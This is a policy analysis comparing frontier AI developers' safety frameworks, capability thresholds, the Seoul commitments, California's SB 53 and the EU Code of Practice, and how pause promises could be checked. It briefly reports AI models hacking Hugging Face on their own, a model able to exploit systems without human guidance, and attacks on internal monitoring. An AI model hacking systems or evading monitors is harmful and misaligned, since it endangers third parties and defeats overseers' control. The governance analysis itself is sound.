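- When one developer has slowed down, have the others slowed too, or taken the chance to get ahead? Sacks's taunt has much more force if a company that stops alone can bring others with it.

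## Whether developers set their capability thresholds at the same level

The leading developers mostly test for the same dangers and describe one threshold, for help with biological weapons, in similar words. But they measure it against different baselines and have promised different responses if a model crosses it.

Differences between companies' promises matter most for a joint pause, because a company can predict its rival's next step only if both have promised the same response.

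### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The broadest comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which checks the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 for nine elements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe.

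These counts are good evidence that the companies now write the same kind of document, but weaker evidence about what the documents require, since a lax threshold counts the same as a strict one. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially. Nvidia and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields than on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others describe dangerous abilities in words.

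The table below lists the names seven large developers use for the dangers METR found most often. The 2026 entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The other entries describe the versions METR compared, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

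| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Non-novel and novel chemical/biological weapons production | No threshold | Automated R&D in key domains | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and Chemical | Cybersecurity | AI Self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | CBRN | Cyber | Machine learning R&D | Harmful manipulation; misalignment |
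| Meta (April 2026) | Chemical & Biological | Cybersecurity | No separate category | Loss of control |
| Microsoft (2025) | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Part of Advanced Autonomy | Other kinds of autonomy |
| Amazon (2025) | CBRN Weapons Proliferation | Offensive Cyber Operations | Automated AI R&D | None |
| xAI (2025) | Part of Malicious Use | Part of Malicious Use | No separate category | Loss of control |

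Some recent changes have brought the developers' lists of dangers closer together. Meta's original framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, Meta added a section on loss of control, which most of the other developers already tracked in some form.

Other changes have gone the opposite way. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and, according to METR, cyber operations. Its current table of thresholds includes none of these. Yet when Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers in June, it included offensive cyber operations among the four risks it wanted companies to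 test for. The company presumably still takes cyberattacks seriously, and other documents address other concerns, according to its policy. But a rival could not learn from the policy what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to hold back a model.

### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) compares four ways a company could decide when a model is dangerous.

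A risk threshold is a numerical limit on the harm a company will tolerate, such as a given chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. People care about this risk, but nobody can estimate it well. For biological attacks, AI developers have nothing comparable to the records of component failures that nuclear engineers use.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, and a company can apply it before the model exists. But it is a crude guide to risk, because a larger training run does not always produce a more dangerous model.

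An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, and the company judges how much its model would contribute. A capability threshold describes what the model can do. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a sensible compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than compute is. Their weakness is that a dangerous capability may not lead to harm, since someone with excellent instructions may still have no laboratory and no way to buy the materials.

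The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) added a distinction that matters more for pauses, between "enabling capability thresholds" and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds". A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and uses the acceptable training or deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or to train further.

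A model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen has crossed an enabling capability threshold. The company may still conclude that the model meets its standard for deployment if filters stop nearly all such requests and the weights are unlikely to be stolen. An announcement that a model has "crossed a threshold" therefore doesn't imply that the company will pause development or deployment.

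The frameworks are vaguest about the threshold for acceptable training or deployment, which determines whether a company stops. According to the Forum's summary, OpenAI judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks". It is hard to tell from these phrases which company's standard is the strictest.

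The Forum does not propose a common level for either kind of threshold. Its June report surveys what members do and leaves the choices to them. It raises one possible approach, in which developers would keep their safety standards at least as stringent as the rest of the field's and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. That could stop standards from slipping, but it would do little to raise them if the whole field started too low. The May brief goes slightly further. It identifies a threshold on which members had already nearly agreed, and suggests that it might be useful for them to agree on a definition of its key word.

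### The biological threshold

By May 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had some version of the same threshold. Roughly, a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus.

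The brief is the best evidence that developers' thresholds have converged. The thresholds agree in substance as well as format, and Anthropic kept the core of its version when it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The brief comes from the companies' own trade body, but it quotes each member's wording, so readers can check the claim.

The next table shows the main differences. The Anthropic row uses the July 2026 policy. The other wordings come from the 2025 frameworks, as the Forum and METR quote them, and Google DeepMind's response comes from its 2026 framework.

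| Developer | Name of threshold | When a model crosses it | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | In 2025, online resources as of 2023; the current wording gives no date | Anthropic keeps up a set package of filters, access controls and security |
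| OpenAI | High | It gives "meaningful" help to people with a basic relevant background in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Its help to people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI | No external deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable; security for the weights |
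| Meta | Outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill can succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | High: meaningful help to someone with a science education on a known threat. Critical: much lower barriers for a low-skilled person | Tools and information currently available | The level guides decisions on safeguards and deployment; both deployment and development can halt |
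| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Its expert-level instruction would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools | Amazon applies safeguards; deployment can halt |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use | Its test results pass a set figure | Not stated in METR's summary | Deployment can halt |

The baseline in the "compared with" column can substantially change how much improvement a company finds. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices take a planning exercise marked out of 100. They average 10 points with the tools of 2021, 15 with what was online in 2023, 35 with everything the public can use today, and 40 with the new model. OpenAI would compare the new model with the 2021 tools and find an improvement of 30 points. The 2023 baseline, which Anthropic used in 2025, would give 25. Amazon would compare the model with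 the tools already available and find an improvement of only 5 points, which it could reasonably call immaterial.

Neither kind of baseline is obviously right. If a company fixes its baseline at 2021, it may guard information that anyone can get from a rival's product. If it keeps moving the baseline forward, it faces what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, five models in a row might each raise novices' performance by 5 points, for a total of 25, without any company crossing its threshold.

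The companies also differ on who counts as a novice. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft puts a person with a science education in its medium-skilled group and has a separate category for people with less skill. A model that greatly helped people with no scientific training could therefore be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI, even though the two frameworks share these labels.

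Every member qualifies the amount of help with "significantly" or a similar word such as "meaningful" or "material", and none of the wordings the Forum quotes gives a figure. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, and that this may make it difficult to compare results between companies.

Some companies have thresholds for help to trained experts as well as novices, but the Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons. In 2025 the threshold concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It now applies when a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

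### Cyberattack

OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold in the summer of 2026. Its framework has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. According to the policy as METR quotes it, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first time it had placed a model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each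 step.

Other developers would have applied quite different rules to the same model. Google DeepMind would have tested it against a critical capability level for cyberattack. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although a model that good at hacking might concern the company under the part of the policy that covers misaligned systems. If the two developers had trained models equally good at hacking in August, only Google DeepMind would have had a documented cyber threshold as a reason to strengthen its safeguards during training.

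OpenAI also decided that its existing rules were no longer adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. The company had also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

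That rule would apply to every such run, even if the model had not crossed a capability threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly organised its precautions by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. This may well be a better way to manage a model that can cause trouble before testing is finished. But it makes the 2025 framework a poor guide to what OpenAI would do today, and no new version had appeared by early December.

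### Automated AI research

A threshold for automated AI research is meant to mark when AI starts to speed up its own development. It is the threshold most relevant to pacing, and companies have had great trouble defining it.

Anthropic's version of the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce still faster progress.

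Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. A developer moving at double speed would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. This is a much stricter test than doubling each researcher's productivity, because researchers who produce twice as much do not necessarily make the field move twice as fast.

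Anthropic revised this wording several times. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, after readers pointed out that the text could equally refer to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, and acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

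Anthropic's threshold has also been hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. On 10 November, the company announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner says, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

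METR, an outside reviewer with access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold. If two careful organisations can disagree about one company's threshold, seven companies could still interpret the same wording differently.

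The companies also differ in what they plan to do once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic promises ambitious research into security, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Google DeepMind requires safeguards before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Neither company commits to automatically stopping further training at the threshold, though Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the weights. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers development, so a model at its Critical level for self-improvement would need safeguards while it is still being developed.

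### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a hypothetical model gives novices measurable help towards a known biological weapon but gives experts none. The novices have science degrees but no experience with weapons. In the invented example given earlier, their scores rise from 10 points with 2021 tools to 40 with the model.

OpenAI's High threshold describes these people, and 30 extra points would probably count as meaningful help. The model does not meet the Critical threshold, which requires it to let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI can continue training the model, but has to secure it during development and can't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

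Google DeepMind would also see a large gain, since its 2025 wording compares the model with a world without generative AI. It would then have to decide whether that gain adds to the expected harm on a severe scale. If so, the model has reached a critical capability level. If the danger is significant but less severe, the model may have reached one of the lower "tracked" levels the company introduced in April 2026.

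In either case, Google DeepMind would have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or training it further. When it decides what is acceptable, it can consider what other public models offer. If a similarly capable model is already available with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may treat the extra risk from its own release as low. The correct response to the same test result could therefore change from one month to the next because a rival had released a model.

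At Anthropic, the model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if its help is significant. It does not reach the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns expertise that only world-leading specialists have. Anthropic has promised to maintain at least its existing protections, which include filters on requests and answers, controls on who can bypass those filters, continual attempts to break them, and security for the model weights. These protections are already running, so the company could apply them to the model and release it.

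Suppose that, a week before the launch, testers find a reliable way to bypass each company's filters. OpenAI would have to hold its model back unless it invoked its competitor clause. Google DeepMind would have to do the same if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, and that judgement could again depend on what rivals had released. Anthropic would have to repair the filters to keep its promise about their robustness, but its policy no longer contains a general rule that development or deployment must wait.

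According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a general commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 because it thought that stopping alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. METR's count of companies with conditions for halting dates from December 2025, before this change, so it makes Anthropic's present commitment look firmer than it is.

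Security shows the gap between plans and recommendations most clearly, because the research organisation RAND has defined a common scale of security levels for model weights, with higher levels meant to withstand more capable thieves. Google DeepMind has raised its standard for misuse risks to a little above level 2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the update. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt something close to level 4 for models that could help make novel chemical or biological weapons. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses. The two companies' figures do not refer to identical thresholds, but they give some idea of how much two careful developers can differ on the security a dangerous model requires.

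In the novice example, all three companies could keep training as long as they had adequately secured the weights. The threshold that the industry comes closest to agreeing on is therefore mainly a reason to delay a release, and it would do little to help a developer that wanted its rivals to stop training more capable models.

### Whether the thresholds ought to match

Companies have some good reasons to differ, and it would be unreasonable to require identical safeguards for every kind of release. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. Meta took this into account in its 2025 framework by assessing the risk of a closed deployment, a limited release and an open release separately.

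This argument supports different responses much better than it supports different capability thresholds. The same instructions help a novice just as much whether they come from Amazon's model or OpenAI's. If 25 points of extra help is dangerous, it seems odd for it to cross one company's threshold but not another's just because they chose different baselines.

The stronger defence of differing thresholds is that nobody yet knows where they belong. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research repeatedly in less than two years. Had the industry adopted the October 2024 version as a common standard, every company might now be bound to a definition that Anthropic has since dropped. Anthropic has also found that specific lists of future safeguards are too rigid, and prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. While the science is this immature, companies may learn more by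 trying different approaches than by all adopting one that could prove wrong.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility in its policy, which is that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It concludes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's 2025 version. It questions whether the framework is "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A company can state how sure it needs to be before it releases a model even if it is still experimenting with its tests.

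New laws have standardised the documents that developers publish more than the levels at which they set their thresholds. As METR quotes them, California's law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let each developer choose its own thresholds. OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented in May as an explanation of how its practices fit these requirements (OpenAI, 2026). According to this document, the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so one developer can legitimately have two official definitions of the risk it is trying to prevent.

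OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. At the end of November, the company proposed that developers share a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Every developer can calculate perplexity, unlike "significant" help to a novice, but it does not directly measure danger. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

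## Whether signing changed what companies did

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, eleven of them by the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. So signing led to some documents, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed how any company trains or releases models, because the main studies of the companies' conduct have no measurements from before they signed.

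### Who delivered a framework

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found and dated the public versions of the companies' frameworks. The table lists the first editions alongside the two summits.

| Company | First public framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Eight months before the Seoul commitments |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Five months before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
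| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Four weeks after Seoul |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Seven months before Magic signed |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before the Paris summit |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days before Paris |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Two days before Paris |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | The day before Paris |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | First day of the summit |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Last day of the summit |
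| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Six days late |

Nvidia had some excuse, because it signed only days before the promise fell due. MLex (2025) reported that it signed on 7 February 2025, together with Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Magic already had a framework by then, but neither 01.AI nor MiniMax has kept the promise.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also includes no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR lists neither among the published frameworks for severe risks.

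The count has stopped growing. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, and Zhu found twelve in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute rechecked Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, and found nothing from either.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework, with no exemption for those that fall behind the frontier. A company without one could argue that it has nothing to write about, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Samsung, for example, probably puts no such model in its phones. But a company that expected to stay behind did not have to sign.

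Some of the twelve documents are also thin. According to METR's December 2025 list of their contents, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, though the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. On a strict reading, six of the twenty signatories had delivered roughly the document they promised.

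### How the companies score against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most careful study of the older White House promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release, and looked for public evidence on each from all sixteen signatories, up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

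The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The commitment with the lowest average score was protecting model weights, at 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that publishes nothing about its security may still protect its weights well.

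The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself raised scores a little, because one indicator was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that passed did so because they were in the Forum. But that indicator is worth only 3.3 points, and the gap is about 34. Members may have learned something from the Forum, but it is at least as likely that the companies that joined were the ones with large safety teams and would have scored well anyway.

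The same doubt applies to the overall score. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, for instance, but a company selling a new model has reason to do that whether or not it signed. Wang and colleagues scored companies as they stood at the end of 2024 and had no earlier score for comparison.

The closest equivalent for the Seoul commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

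Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for such a young field. A more informative benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. The typical framework scores about a third of that. If the companies had been pushing each other to improve, one would expect it to score closer to 54%.

The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct more broadly. For the July 2026 edition of its assessment, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments, came last with 0.33, behind Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, neither of which had signed.

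These grades need careful interpretation because each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The grades also partly reflect whether a company shares the institute's views, since one indicator is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

All three studies rely mainly on what companies publish or volunteer, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. Companies may not disclose good practices, especially in security. They may also publish a measure while doing something else that undermines it. Wang and colleagues, for example, credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, but noted that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. Anthropic and Meta told the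 Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but the institute had no independent way to confirm this.

### Whether companies explained their changes

Published documents are much better evidence about one promise, the Seoul signatories' commitment to explain any change of approach. Anyone can check whether a company kept it by comparing successive versions of its framework with what the company said about the changes.

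Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next across twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Where a company published an account of its revision, a reader could not fully identify 64% of the substantive changes from that account. The figure falls to 30% if the account gets credit for naming the general class of commitment that changed.

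xAI published no account at all of any of its four revisions. One of those revisions changed almost nothing, but another made 44 substantive changes. It is hard to see how that fits the promise to explain.

The 75% figure makes the revisions look worse than they were because it leaves out the 173 new commitments they added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 framework alone. Counting those additions, slightly under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and most of the cross-checking, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codings agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker and less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75% figure is probably more reliable than the 64% figure.

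### What signing caused

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks months before the Seoul summit, so signing the commitments cannot explain why they wrote them. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the announcement and may well have had the summit in mind. Magic also wrote its framework before signing. A joint pause would most need the agreement of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for these three the commitments mainly gave international recognition to work they had already started.

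The best evidence that signing mattered is that seven companies published their first frameworks within a fortnight in February 2025. No American law required them to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, the previous year, and *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* shows that Senator Scott Wiener did not turn its successor into a transparency measure until July 2025. But the European Union had passed its AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models due that August, so the companies could see that they would probably need such a document soon. That might explain why they wrote one in 2025, but not why six of them published in the nine days that ended with the summit.

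A public promise with a deadline, a government host and a list of named companies can lead a firm to produce a document it didn't have before. This worked for about seven companies, or eight counting Naver, and failed for eight others.

But a company can easily write a document that only describes what it already does. Delaying a profitable model would be much better evidence that the promise binds, and here the record is poor. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competitors' behavior. The companies might have retreated further if they had never signed, but if signing had constrained them much, one would expect their pledges to have held up better.

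### How the promises became law

In 2025 and 2026, California and the European Union both gave safety frameworks legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 is more than a disclosure rule, because a developer that departs from its published practices is breaking the law. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that it is still unclear exactly what counts as a violation.

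If a company's framework promises outside testing before every major release and the company skips the tests to launch a week earlier, it risks bad publicity under the Seoul commitments. In California, it also risks a $1 million fine, but the week's lead might be worth more than that.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an optional way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework for models that pose systemic risks and give it to the AI Office.

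| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it | Publish it and comply with it | Give it to the AI Office |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, but they must be measurable |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | Send them to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
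| Stopping | If the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | Only where the company's own framework promises it | If the company judges the risks unacceptable |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |

The new rules stay close to the voluntary design. They mostly add peripheral requirements, such as deadlines, duties to report incidents and, in Europe, rules about who inside the company is responsible for what. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four separate jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The New York and Illinois laws also cover frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

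The dates of later revisions suggest that companies took these rules seriously. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. On 30 December, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the statute's own term. OpenAI published a second document, focused on compliance, the following May.

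Legal duties seem to have led Anthropic to cover more risks in writing. Its compliance framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for it. But Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's first three versions from its hosting site, so outsiders can read the list of changes but can't check it against the earlier texts.

In other cases, the law seems to have led a company to weaken its commitments to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. xAI's earlier framework said that it would deploy a system only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which was a lax standard but one that anyone could check. In June 2026 xAI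 replaced it with a general statement, using vocabulary close to the European Code's, that it would judge whether each "systemic risk" was acceptable.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the voluntary commitments made these laws easier to pass. The companies had agreed to follow the White House commitments only until regulation covered the same issues. In SB 53's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, the legislature credits the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. The Frontier Model Forum had also already published its guidance. California's legislators could therefore require something many companies already had, rather than create a new duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

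The other reading is that the law had to do what the forums couldn't. According to the same legislative finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design in its sample, partly because companies revise them on their own. The companies also did not generally welcome the move from voluntary commitments to legal requirements. Meta lobbied against SB 1047, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). OpenAI opposed SB 53, and asked California to strengthen it only after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

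The first reading explains the shape of the laws well. The second is right that a penalty was missing, but it overstates what the laws have achieved so far. They have not brought any new companies onto the public list of twelve. Zhu found that companies left 60% of their substantive changes unannounced or only partly announced before SB 53 took effect, and 67% afterwards. With so few revisions the difference may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and that Wiener now regards the narrowing of the law as a mistake.

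The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and no voluntary forum can compel answers to such questions.

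Because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, developers have a reason to promise less. There is no clear evidence that the law has weakened commitments across the industry. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment. But the leading developers have already loosened their promises to stop, so their rivals have less to rely on even though California can now punish a broken promise.

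## Whether anyone can check that a developer keeps its promises

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework only if somebody discovers the violation. A joint pause also depends on detecting violations. A developer's competitors most need to know whether it is keeping to the pause, but it has good commercial reasons to hide almost everything from them.

Developers make three kinds of promise that need checking: to test their models honestly, to apply the safeguards that a crossed threshold requires, and to stop or slow training. Someone who can check the testing may be unable to check a pause, because testers examine a model that already exists, while a company breaking a pause would be training one they have never seen.

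| What the developer promised | What a checker would need to see | Outsiders who have seen some of it |
|---|---|---|
| To test its models honestly | The model with its filters off, all the results, and a record of how hard the testers tried | METR, at several companies; government testers, for some models |
| To apply the required safeguards | Filters, monitoring and security controls in operation, and the results of attempts to break them | Two researchers who attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring; anyone who attacks a released model's filters |
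| To stop or slow training | A complete list of the developer's chips, records of what each one did, and grounds for believing that it has no others | METR saw some of Anthropic's data on training compute; no company has announced a full check |

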